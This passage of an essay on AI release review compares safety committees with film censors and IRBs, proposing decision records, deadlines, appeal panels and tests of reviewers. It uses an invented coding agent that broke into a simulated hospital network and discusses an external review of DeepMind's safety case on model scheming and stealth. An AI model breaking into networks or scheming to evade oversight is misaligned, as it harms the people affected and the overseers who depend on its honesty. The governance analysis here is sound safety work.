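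OpenAI could meet part of that demand without publishing anything dangerous. The committee could explain each delay to the attorneys general in confidence, at the meetings the agreements already require, and publish its reasons once engineers had fixed the fault. OpenAI could include the count in its annual public report. Anthropic (2026) ends its annual report with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If OpenAI gave the SSC similar space, Kolter could describe the committee's year under his own name and would be answerable for anything he left vague.

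### The decision record

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a more demanding form of answerability. When a company claims that somebody can stop a dangerous system, they want the claim to include four things:

- a named person who owns the decision;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect;
- a number that somebody else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
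- a stop that the company has used, or tested under independent observation, or else an admission that it has done neither.

One proposal would require the company to record every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the result. Someone would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The challengers' names would stay with the supervisor, so that a junior employee could object without being punished for it.

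The proposal mainly targets people who say yes too easily, but the same record can restrain reviewers who say no. Take the invented coding agent that broke into a simulated hospital network, and suppose that this time the committee reads the file properly. Its entry might look like this:

| | Full record, for the supervisor | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Helen Marsh, chair of the review committee | Helen Marsh, chair of the review committee |
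| Decision | 5 March: delay the launch planned for 9 March | 5 March: delay the launch planned for 9 March |
| Evidence | The testing team's logs of one run in which the agent broke into the network | A security test |
| Challenges | A named product manager: one run proves little, and waiting may lose a $3 million customer. A named engineer: the committee should refuse outright. Marsh answered both in writing | Two people challenged the decision |
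| Number | 60 repeat runs, with no break-ins allowed | 60 further tests |
| Stop | 2 March: engineers shut down a trial version in 11 minutes while an outsider watched | Tested on 2 March |
| Outcome | 4 break-ins in 60 runs. Engineers restricted the agent's permissions. No break-ins in the next 60. Launched on 30 March | Tests found a fault, engineers fixed it, and the company launched the agent on 30 March |

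The pass mark gives everyone something definite to dispute. An agent that broke in 5% of the time would have slightly less than a 5% chance of getting through 60 runs without breaking in (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The product manager can argue that 60 runs are too many and the engineer that they are too few. Because Marsh wrote the number down on 5 March, neither she nor the product manager can quietly change it after seeing whether the agent passes.

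Marsh would have found it harder to write an entry for the third round on the disclaimer, because she would have had to put something under "evidence" and the wording of a disclaimer rarely supplies any. Having to sign such an entry might have persuaded her to drop the matter.

Withholding names gives less protection than it seems to. If only one engineer had read the logs, everybody in the company could guess who wanted an outright refusal. The scheme also needs a supervisor outside the company's control, and appointing and paying that supervisor creates further problems.

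### Blame and paperwork

A person named as responsible for a decision may choose whichever option is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. For a safety reviewer, the easiest option to defend is often refusal, because nobody can prove that an unreleased model would have been harmless. The record could therefore make an overcautious reviewer even more cautious.

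They propose judging the decision on what its owner knew at the time, so that a reasonable approval counts in her favour even if it turned out badly. They concede that this only narrows the problem. Examining some refusals as closely as the approvals that went wrong would help, as would requiring the owner to write down what people lose by waiting. Marsh's entry mentions the customer only because the product manager complained.

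The opposite danger is that naming one person lets everyone else relax. Other committee members may stop reading the logs if they know Marsh will take the blame. Partly for this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to preserve the whole chain of evidence and challenge.

Staff can also write records for show, by making a decision first and then inventing a challenge and a response to it. IRBs have shown how readily people produce paperwork when inspectors check for it. Timestamps kept by the supervisor would expose the most obvious cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, but a team could inflate that too, by submitting a plan it never intended to carry out and then improving it when challenged.

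The workload could be heavy, since the record is meant to cover decisions made long before a release, such as which incidents staff class as minor. If a model involved 300 such decisions and each entry took two hours, the record would take 600 hours. A sensible compromise would be a full entry for releases and restarts and a line or two for small decisions, which are still worth recording. At OpenAI, somebody who saw agents reaching the internet in late May evidently didn't treat it as an emergency, and nobody outside the company knows who that was or what they were thinking.

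The evidence for the proposal is thin. Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty precedents, from football referees to Toyota's assembly lines, but acknowledge that these illustrate the idea and don't show that it would work for AI. They also disclose that three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review.

Even a perfect record only makes the body that keeps it answerable. If it can change nothing, they write, "the name is decoration." A review body's overseers therefore need a penalty they can impose, and their choice determines whether it restrains reviewers or stops them from doing their job. Making a committee reconsider, or correcting its procedure, leaves its veto intact. Removing a chair who hides evidence or won't give reasons also seems fair, if the person who removes her has no stake in the launch. But if the chief executive could dismiss Marsh in April for the delay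 in March, her successor would be unlikely to order the 60 runs.

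## Deadlines, burden of proof and appeal

Helen Marsh, the invented chair who delayed a coding agent in March, specified how many test runs would end the delay. If she had instead left the file on her desk without deciding, the launch team would have had no reasons to dispute and no decision to appeal. American film censors could stop a film in much the same way until 1965, when the Supreme Court took away that power but did not abolish the censors.

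### *Freedman v. Maryland*

In 1962 Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore cinema owner, decided to challenge Maryland's film censorship law together with the distributor Times Film. MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland (1965)*, an encyclopedia entry by the historian Laura Wittern-Keller, describes the film he chose, *Revenge at Daybreak*, as unobjectionable. He showed it without submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but a court still convicted him of showing it without a licence.

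The year before, the Supreme Court had rejected the broader argument that a city may never require exhibitors to submit films in advance. Freedman accepted that ruling and challenged Maryland's procedure. The board had no deadline for a decision. If it refused a film, the exhibitor could ask for a second viewing, then go to a Baltimore court, then to the state's highest court, and the ban stayed in force throughout. In the only reported case that gave the timing, the first court ruling came after four months and the final ruling, in the film's favor, came after six.

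The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Freedman. A state could still make exhibitors submit their films, but only with three safeguards:

- The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor has to license the film or go to court, and any ban before the court rules must be as brief as possible.
- The court has to reach a final decision promptly.

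Because the censor bears the burden of proof, it cannot refuse a film on a hunch and leave the exhibitor to show that the film is harmless. It also cannot block a film by failing to decide, since it must act within a fixed period. A prompt judgment keeps the censor from winning just because its opponents run out of money or patience. Justice Brennan saw that one film, like one book for Rhode Island's distributors, might not be worth a long lawsuit to an exhibitor, or to a distributor who could show it in most of the rest of the country.

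Brennan also doubted that censors would give free speech enough weight, since "the censor's business is to censor". He noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case. There were only three, and distributors probably appealed only their strongest cases, but exhibitors who didn't sue were still bound by the same board's decisions. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought no safeguards could be enough and would have ended film censorship altogether.

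### What happened to the film boards

Four states still had film review boards. New York stopped reviewing films in 1965, according to the New York State Archives' *Film Scripts*, and the Kansas and Virginia boards closed in 1966. Only Maryland rewrote its law, in April 1965. The version in the Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 1970* gave the board five days to license a film and, if it refused, three more to apply to a court. The court then had five days to hold a hearing and watch the film, and two to rule. The board had the burden of proof.

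The process up to that ruling could take about 15 days, and an appeal took longer. In an early case under the new law, 71 days passed between the film's submission and the final appeal ruling, including ten that the applicant lost by appealing late. In *Star v. Preller* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland found this fast enough and upheld the law. It also accepted that an exhibitor who showed the film while the case was pending would still commit an offence. After a reconsideration, the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the result in 1974, with four justices dissenting. In 1968, the Supreme Court had ruled that Chicago's procedure was too slow, because the city could take 50 to 57 days before it went to court.

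One reading of this history is that review bodies can't survive fair procedure. Three of the four states gave up within two years, even though the Court had told them how to continue. If the same is true of AI companies, managers could put an end to a safety committee just by making it justify every refusal to someone else.

The other reading is that fair procedure ends only the bodies that can't justify their refusals. Maryland's board worked under the new rules for 16 years. Virginia's censors could probably have managed the extra work too. According to the Zinn Education Project, they rejected 157 of more than 52,000 films between 1922 and 1966, fewer than four a year, and 38 of the rejected films later won approval. They also ordered changes to more than 2,000 films, about 45 a year, but many distributors would have made a small cut rather than wait for a hearing.

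The second reading fits the evidence better. By 1965 the Supreme Court had already rejected sacrilege and the advocacy of adultery as grounds for banning a film, so the boards had little left to prove except obscenity. But public tastes were also changing, and four boards are too few to separate the effect of procedure from other causes.

The comparison is encouraging for a safety committee with good evidence. Marsh could show any judge that her agent broke into the network in 4 of 60 runs. But a committee with a well-founded worry that nobody can test yet would do badly under the same rules, so an AI company shouldn't copy them unchanged.

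### The one-way rule on IRB refusals

American institutional review boards (IRBs) have nearly the opposite arrangement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, university officials can overturn an IRB's approval but not its refusal. The Food and Drug Administration has the same rule for the research it regulates (eCFR, *§ 56.112 Review by institution*).

This protects the board from the people most likely to want a study for the wrong reasons. A dean who stands to lose a $5 million grant can argue with the board but can't approve the study over its objection, whereas a chief executive who may overrule a safety committee has that power.

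The rule doesn't help a researcher whose harmless study the board has refused, because later reviewers can add refusals but can't overturn the board's, even when they spot a mistake. If a board wrongly refuses 5% of harmless studies and the university's officials wrongly refuse 2% of the rest, together they stop about 6.9% of harmless studies (1 − 0.95 × 0.98). The Common Rule requires a board to give written reasons for a refusal and let the researcher respond, so Schneider's complaint that boards need not explain themselves is too strong. But the response goes to the same board that refused the study.

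Other countries allow appeals. Canada's national policy on research ethics requires institutions to provide an appeal committee that includes no members of the board whose decision is in dispute. In Britain, an applicant whose study is rejected can ask for a different committee to consider it. An American university could probably offer appeals without a change in the law by setting up its appeal panel as an IRB, because the federal rule requires the approval of "an IRB", not of a particular one.

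Researchers might then look for a lenient board. Allowing only one appeal and giving the panel the first board's reasons would limit this. The one-way rule is valuable because it keeps officials with an interest in the study from approving it. A panel with no such interest would not bring back that danger.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

Film censors had to prove their case because the Court valued free speech highly. An IRB may approve a study only if it finds that the study meets the federal criteria, so the study cannot proceed if the board is unconvinced. Release review needs to place the burden of proof sometimes on the reviewers and sometimes on the team seeking release, because that burden determines the outcome whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

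Marsh's agent, once repaired, got through 60 runs without a break-in. An agent that broke in 1% of the time would pass that test more often than not (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). These runs don't prove that the rate is above 1% or that it is below, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The company would launch if the reviewers had to prove that the rate was above 1%, but would wait if the launch team had to prove that it was below. The launch team would need about 300 clean runs to prove this with the usual 95% confidence (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

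The launch team should always have to supply the evidence. A safety committee can't examine a model without the company's logs, computers and engineers, whereas a film censor could watch a film as easily as its exhibitor could. If the reviewers had to produce the proof, the team could get its launch approved by not running the tests.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof should depend on whether the company could undo the harm. If the model runs on the company's own servers and the worst likely result is a tasteless answer, the reviewers should have to show that harm is likely. If the company wants to publish the weights of a model that might help somebody start an epidemic, the launch team should have to show that the risk is below the release threshold.

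Reviewers could abuse that second rule by naming a catastrophe every time. To rule out a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, the team would need about 300,000 clean ones. At an hour per run on ten machines, that would take more than three years. So the burden of proof should pass to the launch team only when the reviewers point to a test result, or a missing test, that makes the catastrophe a real possibility for this model.

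The team could then respond without more runs, for example by showing that the model can't help a novice with even the early steps of growing a virus, or that only a few vetted laboratories will have access. These arguments can be wrong, since a model may perform badly in a test because the testers prompted it poorly. But both sides can check such arguments in weeks.

### What happens when a deadline passes

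A deadline needs a rule for what happens if the reviewers miss it. Allowing the company to release the model at that point gives an impatient team a reason to submit a huge, disorganised file just before a holiday, while keeping the release blocked lets an obstinate reviewer stop it by doing nothing.

When a review misses its deadline, release is the better default for ordinary risks, because the company can correct its mistakes. For grave or permanent risks, the launch should wait while the case goes automatically to someone else who must decide it by a fixed date. One reason to wait is that the launch team will press for a late decision, but the people a dangerous model might hurt won't know that anyone has missed a deadline.

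An emergency stop has to take effect before anyone debates whether it is justified. *Freedman*'s second safeguard still applies, because a temporary stop can easily become permanent if nobody has to defend it. Whoever ordered the stop could have three days to give written reasons, after which the review committee would confirm it or let the work resume.

The US government controlled releases in June 2026 without any such dates. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models. According to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government could have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days,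 and some in the industry wanted 14.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026). The government relaxed the controls 18 days later. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had been working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June. By 8 July it had permission for a broad launch.

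Both delays were shorter than Maryland's 71-day film case. But on 12 June Anthropic could not know whether it would wait 18 days or 18 months, so it could hardly plan for its customers. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps to give itself the power to override the restriction. The administration finalised its vetting framework in August but did not publish it, so developers also have no public standard to hold it to.

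Courts have not settled whether the Constitution requires *Freedman*'s safeguards when the government restricts an AI model. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against export rules on encryption software, calling them a prepublication licensing scheme that gave officials "boundless discretion". The court later withdrew that opinion, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* notes. These constitutional limits don't bind a company's own review committee, so it will have such safeguards only if the company adopts them or a law requires them.

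### Who should hear an appeal

A chief executive who has promised investors a launch date is a poor judge of an appeal against a delay. The OpenAI Foundation's directors would also be awkward judges, because the foundation owns a large share of the company. An expert from a rival company has the opposite interest, because their employer would benefit from a delay.

A company could instead keep a list of perhaps nine outside experts and draw three for each appeal. They would own no shares in the company or its competitors, and would get the same fee whatever they decided. The panel would need the test logs and enough time to read them, because a panel that knows only what the two sides choose to tell it will probably favour whichever side presents its case better.

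This panel should be able to overturn a refusal, which no one can do for an American researcher under the one-way rule. If the panel could only send the case back, a stubborn committee could keep refusing. When a release could cause permanent harm, a company might require all three panellists to agree before it goes ahead, so that one expert's doubts could keep the refusal in force.

Employees should be able to appeal against approvals too. Maryland's courts heard only from people whose films the board had stopped, so they could correct the board only by making it more lenient. If the same were true at an AI company, its reviewers would learn that a refusal might lead to an embarrassing defeat but an approval never would. An engineer who thinks the committee has overlooked a dangerous test result should therefore have the same right to a hearing as the launch team.

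### A sample calendar

The following calendar uses invented numbers and is for a company that wants to release a model on its own servers. A risk is "grave" if the reviewers have described a permanent or very large harm in writing and cited evidence for it. Any other risk is "ordinary."

| Day | Step | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The launch team submits the final model, the test logs and the planned safeguards | No review and no launch |
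| 3 | The committee lists anything missing, which it may do only once. The clock stops until the team supplies it | The file counts as complete |
| 15 | The committee approves, restricts or refuses the release, with written reasons | Ordinary risk: the team may launch. Grave risk: the launch waits and the case goes to the appeal panel |
| 25 | The committee's only extension ends. To get it, the committee must have explained in writing which test it needs and what result would settle the matter | The same as on day 15 |
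| 35 | The panel rules on any appeal or missed deadline | Ordinary risk: the team may launch. Grave risk: the launch waits, and the directors must replace the panel within three days |
| 60 days after a restriction begins | The restriction expires unless the committee renews it with current evidence | Ordinary risk: it lapses. Grave risk: it stays until the panel rules |

Suppose a reviewer dislikes the wording of a disclaimer. He can't get an extension, because no test would settle the matter. If he says nothing by day 15, the team may launch. If he insists that the disclaimer poses a grave risk, the panel will reject his argument by day 35 at the latest. That could still delay the launch by 20 days, longer than the twelve-day delay in the original example, so the deadlines limit how long a stubborn reviewer can delay a launch but don't prevent the delay. He would also have to sign his name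 to the claim that a disclaimer threatened a catastrophe, which most people would be reluctant to do.

Suppose the chief executive has told investors that the agent will launch on day 10, and the team leaves the logs of the hospital test out of the file. The committee asks for them on day 3 and receives them on day 10. The clock stops for those seven days, so the committee's decision is due on day 22. On day 22 the committee asks for 60 repeat runs, which extends its deadline to day 32. The team would have had its answer a week earlier if it had sent the logs at the start. If the team submits a new version of the model during the review, the clock restarts from zero.

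The chief executive could avoid most of this by choosing the launch date later. Brennan suggested that exhibitors might submit a film early enough to "safely advertise the opening", and an AI company can plan a launch the same way. OpenAI instead set the launch date for GPT-4o before its safety review was finished.

Fifteen days is too short to review some models and longer than others need. A minor update might need two days, while a model with a new ability might need a month of tests. A company could set a different period for each class of model, as long as it does so before anyone submits one. Otherwise the launch team and the reviewers will argue about the period for every model, each already knowing which length would suit them.

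Expiry dates also create work. If a company has 40 restrictions in force and reviewers spend two hours renewing each one every 60 days, renewals take about 480 hours a year. The company could set longer periods for undisputed restrictions. Without expiry dates, though, a limit that engineers made unnecessary in April might still be in force in December because nobody remembered to remove it.

The expiry dates should apply to the restrictions, not to the committee. Maryland's censors survived court challenges, but a 1978 law on evaluating regulatory programmes set 1 July 1981 as the end date for their board (Maryland State Archives, *Maryland Manual, 1981-82*, 1981). The legislature did not renew the board, and it closed. If an AI company's review committee had an end date, managers who were tired of it could let it lapse.

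## How to tell whether review works

The number of releases a review committee stops doesn't by itself show whether review works. Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each release twelve models in a year and report that their review committees stopped none. All of Alder's models are safe, but Birch releases three dangerous ones because its committee has no power.

Further facts would help to tell the two committees apart. At Alder, engineers dropped two models in the spring after the models failed tests the committee requires. At Birch, a reviewer objected to a launch in June, and the team launched on the planned day without answering the objection. Alder's committee can open the test logs, while Birch's gets a two-page summary.

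These facts would show that Alder's committee has some influence, but not that it would notice a danger the engineers had missed. If a committee has seen only safe models, its record can't show whether it would spot an unsafe one. To find out, somebody would have to give both committees a file with a serious fault and watch what they did.

### What regulators know about IRBs

Regulators have overseen IRBs for half a century, but in 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the two agencies responsible for some 2,300 boards had never assessed whether the boards protect research participants. OHRP and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) check whether boards follow the rules, and they inspect few of them. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. OHRP aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and at that rate it would need more than 500 years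 to visit every board.

GAO recommended that OHRP collect accurate figures on how many studies boards review, that each agency assess every year whether it inspects enough boards, and that the health department look for ways to measure effectiveness. The department agreed. In May 2026 GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, two of them partially addressed, and its latest progress notes were from 2024. The FDA found that independent boards, which don't belong to the institutions whose research they review, handled about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

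The department asked its advisory committee on human research, SACHRP (2023), how to measure review boards' effectiveness. Inspections, staff training and accreditation are practical measures, but the committee called them proxies. Inspectors mostly check things they can count, such as whether enough members attended a meeting, and seldom ask whether a study's risks were reasonable. SACHRP also warned that boards might respond to any new measure by "teaching to the standard", as schools do with exam targets.

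As of 2015, academic research had not established how to measure whether ethics review works. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) screened 4,234 titles and found 198 empirical studies of ethics review. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either in a way others could measure. None of the 198 was a controlled trial of review procedures. About three-quarters looked at administration, and only seven studied the people who take part in research.

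*Institutional Review Board Assessment* (Rosenfeld, 2020) explains why counting injured participants doesn't show whether an IRB works. Hardly any similar research happens without review, so there is little to compare the numbers with. Even researchers who escaped one board would have learned their habits in a system shaped by ethics review. An IRB also has to decide whether risks are justified rather than remove them all, so a participant can be hurt in a study that the board was right to approve.

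Schneider, who would abolish IRBs, is right that there is no good evidence of their benefits, but nobody has run a study that could have found it.

### One proposal and 18 boards

Agreement between boards is easier to test. The sociologist Laura Stark gave the chairs of 18 boards the same hypothetical proposal for a study of whether companies screen former convicts differently by race. Inside Higher Ed reported that the responses were "very different" but did not say how many boards would have approved the study.

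Stark (2007) argues in *Victims in Our Own Minds?* that boards differ because their members reason from cases they have handled before. Stark calls the resulting rules of thumb "local precedents". They keep a board consistent with its own past decisions but not with other boards. For example, a board that once had a complaint about tape recordings might be strict about them for years, while a board across town never mentions them.

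Schrag quotes Scott Atran, the anthropologist who wanted to interview failed suicide bombers, as arguing that if boards can't agree, their judgements can't be valid. That is correct when a question has one right answer. If nine of 18 boards approved a study and nine refused it, at least nine would be wrong. SACHRP replies that ethical principles can conflict, so two boards may reasonably weigh them differently. This reply is more convincing for a borderline study than for a routine survey. Agreement between boards would not prove that their judgements are valid either, since all 18 could refuse the same harmless study.

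Rosenfeld would have each board check its own consistency and explain why it treated two similar studies differently. A board could game this by treating every study alike, which he finds as troubling as arbitrary decisions. An AI company has only one review committee, but it could occasionally split the members into two panels and give both the same file. If one panel asked for 60 more test runs and the other approved the launch, the company would know that its decisions depended partly on which members reviewed the file.

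### The fake surgical device

GAO ran a much tougher test in 2008 and 2009, which Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. Undercover investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address. They forged a medical licence for its researcher and wrote a plan to test a product, Adhesiabloc, on women recovering from surgery. According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, they modelled Adhesiabloc on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market. They sent the plan to three independent boards.

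One board, Coast IRB, unanimously approved the plan after minor edits, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device, and nobody at Coast checked, though a search of the FDA's online database would have turned up no clearance. Another board asked to see the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and one of its employees later called the plan "junk". A member of the third board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

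Coast had rejected one of 356 proposals over five years, according to data presented at the congressional hearing. Before the test, Coast could have said that its clients sent it good studies, as Alder might say of its engineers. The fake device made that explanation much harder to believe. GAO reported in 2023 that Coast had agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

The investigators also set up a fake review board, which the federal government registered through an online form without checking the details. They advertised "Fast Approval!" and a real company asked the board to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery, although nobody on the board had medical expertise.

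The test is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because the investigators tested only three boards and chose ones whose initial paperwork looked relatively light. Even if they had picked three at random, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to about 90%. Rosenfeld adds that detecting an obviously unethical study is a minimum level of competence, so a board could pass such a test without being good. The investigators also sent no harmless proposal, so they couldn't tell whether the two vigilant boards were also refusing work they should have approved.

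### How boards judge scientific merit

A badly designed trial exposes patients to risk without teaching anyone anything, so boards are supposed to check that a study is good enough to justify its risks. *Flying Blind* (Shum, Hey and colleagues, 2024) searched for words connected with good study design in the guidance that 35 non-profit institutions give their boards and applicants. About 97% of the institutions mentioned the risks of the treatment, but only 53% used a word such as "blind", which would suggest that somebody checks for bias. About 10% mentioned confounders, which are other differences between patient groups that could explain a trial's results.

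The search gave an institution credit for any use of a word, so an institution could quickly raise its score by pasting in a paragraph, without changing how its board reviewed. Conversely, a board with a good statistician might look for confounders without written instructions. Interviews are a little more revealing. Shum and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some board members admitted that they ignored scientific merit and others said they weren't qualified to judge it. Lidz and colleagues got closer still to the decision by listening to meetings.

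### What happened after boards reviewed less

The revised Common Rule cut the amount of review in 2019. Kusterbeck reports that Min-Fu Tsan compared the years before and after the change at more than 100 Veterans Affairs facilities, covering 2016 to 2024. The number of exempt studies rose by 259%, and the number needing continuing review by an institutional review board fell by 44%.

Tsan tracked five measures of how well the facilities protected participants. Two did not change: serious unexpected injuries caused by research, and research done without IRB approval. The other three got worse. More researchers failed to get informed consent, failed to get permission to use health records, or kept working after their continuing review had lapsed.

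Tsan concludes that the revised rule appears to have impaired protection. The data are suggestive, but there was no comparison group, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals midway through the period. Serious injuries are probably too rare for a modest increase to show up, so the lack of an increase is weak support for lighter review. Enrolling patients without their consent also wrongs them even if nobody gets hurt. An AI company that trims its reviews could likewise go a few years without an accident while its staff grew careless about logs and permissions. To detect this, it would have to track those habits as well as accidents.

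### How people can game the measures

The number of stopped releases is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Kolter says the SSC formally requested two delays, which is more informative than a count of zero. But a committee could raise its count by delaying trivial launches, or keep it at zero by privately persuading teams to withdraw their models before it had to decide. A company should therefore also count withdrawals and record what risk each stop was meant to prevent.

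The number of decisions that changed after a challenge is better evidence, because it includes cases in which reviewers had influence without refusing anything. But teams can inflate it by submitting plans they never meant to carry out, and reviewers may inflate it too. The committee that spent three rounds on a disclaimer, for example, could report three changes. If an outsider sorted changes by whether they reduced a specific risk, the committee would also have to report that none of its three did.

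A review that takes months may signal overreach, and a very quick approval may mean that nobody read the file. Kutz cites a 1996 GAO report that some IRBs spent only a minute or two on each study. But Rosenfeld points out that some boards start counting when an application arrives and others only when staff agree that it is complete. A committee that counts the second way can improve its figures by sending files back as incomplete. Averages also hide the cases that matter most. If a committee takes two days over each of nine models and 82 days over a tenth, its mean is ten days and its median is two, and neither figure reveals the 82-day review that people are angry about. It is more useful to publish every review time, counted from the first submission, and explain the longest.

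Serious incidents in approved releases are too rare to show quickly whether review works, though they seem to be the fairest measure. Suppose each model a good committee approves has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, and each model a bad committee approves has a 2% chance. With ten releases a year, the good committee has a 90% chance of a year without a serious incident (0.99¹⁰) and the bad one has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰), so one such year hardly distinguishes them. A company can also reduce its count by not looking for incidents or by classing them as minor. It would learn more by checking the review file after each incident for warnings that nobody had followed up.

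Nobody can directly count the harmless models a committee refuses, but outside experts can estimate the number by rereading a sample of old files, with approvals and refusals mixed together and the outcomes removed. They should judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. A committee could hide its refusals by calling them deferrals, so the sample should include everything that remained unreleased after, say, 90 days. If a competitor releases a similar model, tracking what happens to it also provides some evidence.

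### Planting faults in AI review files

Of these measures, only mock submissions let the tester know the right answer in advance. An AI company can't easily invent a model for its committee to review, because the members know roughly what the engineers are building. But somebody outside the launch team could alter a copy of a real submission, for instance by removing the logs of a worrying security test, and see whether the committee asked for them. The tester would have to reveal the change before the committee's decision took effect, so that no real launch depended on the altered submission.

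Half of the altered files should contain a serious fault and the other half only cosmetic ones, such as a clumsy disclaimer or a bad joke in a demonstration, so that the test also detects overreach. A rubber-stamp committee would pass all of them, while an obstructive one would stop them all. A committee that stopped only the files with cosmetic faults would be both too lenient and too strict.

A test needs more than a few planted faults, because a committee that misses 30% of serious faults would still catch all five out of five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but all ten out of ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Reviewers may also learn to recognise the altered files and read only those carefully, or a friendly manager may tip them off. The tester can make the altered files harder to recognise by copying faults from real incidents and varying how well they are hidden. Each test also takes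 reviewers' time, and members may resent being tricked unless they agreed to the tests beforehand.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. The company used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

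*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They praised the company for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, but found serious gaps in that reasoning.

Severe harm may not require much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of the ordinary checks were enough. These were accidents, so they don't show what a scheming model would do, but they do suggest that a model with the same access might not have to hide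 very cleverly.

Barrett and colleagues judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack such stealth in real use. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case or explained whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

All this is good evidence about DeepMind's argument but very little evidence about its reviewers. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. If DeepMind did use it, its reviewers may have noticed the same gaps and demanded more tests, or they may have approved it without noticing them. Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of a model can't justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the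 organisation and its procedures, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power already require.

DeepMind could test its internal reviewers by comparing their list of problems with one from an outside review. Suppose the internal reviewers found 12 serious problems and the outsiders found ten, with six on both lists. The internal reviewers caught 60% of what the outsiders found. If they also caught 60% of all the serious problems, there would be about 20 in total (12 ÷ 0.6). The two groups together found 16, so about four would remain unnoticed. The true number would probably be higher, because some problems are hard for everyone to see. The internal reviewers would have to submit their list before seeing the outsiders' list, so that they couldn't copy it.

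The exercise took about four months of one person's work, which is a lot to fit in before a launch. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a review could be much faster, but they think closer contact with DeepMind would have let them reject the safety case early and ask for the missing information before spending more time on it.

### Scores for safety frameworks

Scores for companies' published safety frameworks are even further removed from what reviewers do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked twelve companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most of them could promise much more using practices that already exist. The scores predate the third version of Anthropic's policy, which came out in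 February 2026.

These scores rate documents, so companies could earn marks even for poor processes and broken promises. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. A company could also raise its score a good deal just by writing its documents more carefully. Nor does a high score guarantee that information reaches the reviewers. OpenAI came second, yet there is no public sign that anyone told the SSC about the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack. A falling score is more useful, because it may reveal that a company has quietly withdrawn a promise.

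### A short set of measures

No single figure can detect both overreach and hollowing out reliably, but five measures together would make either hard to hide.

| Measure | Sign of overreach | Sign of hollowing out | Protection against gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered files, half with serious faults and half with cosmetic ones | The committee stops files with only cosmetic faults | The committee passes files with serious faults | An outsider writes them and varies the difficulty |
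| Outsiders' second reading of old decisions | They would have approved many of the refusals | They would have refused many of the approvals | They choose the sample and don't see the outcomes |
| Changes the committee obtained | Many changes, few of which reduce a specific risk | Almost no changes, even after bad test results | An outsider sorts the changes |
| Time from first submission to decision | Long waits that produce no new evidence | Very quick approval of high-risk models | The company publishes every review time |
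| Review files of releases that later caused incidents | None, because this measure covers only approvals | The file contains an ignored warning, or there is no file | Outsiders can report incidents too |

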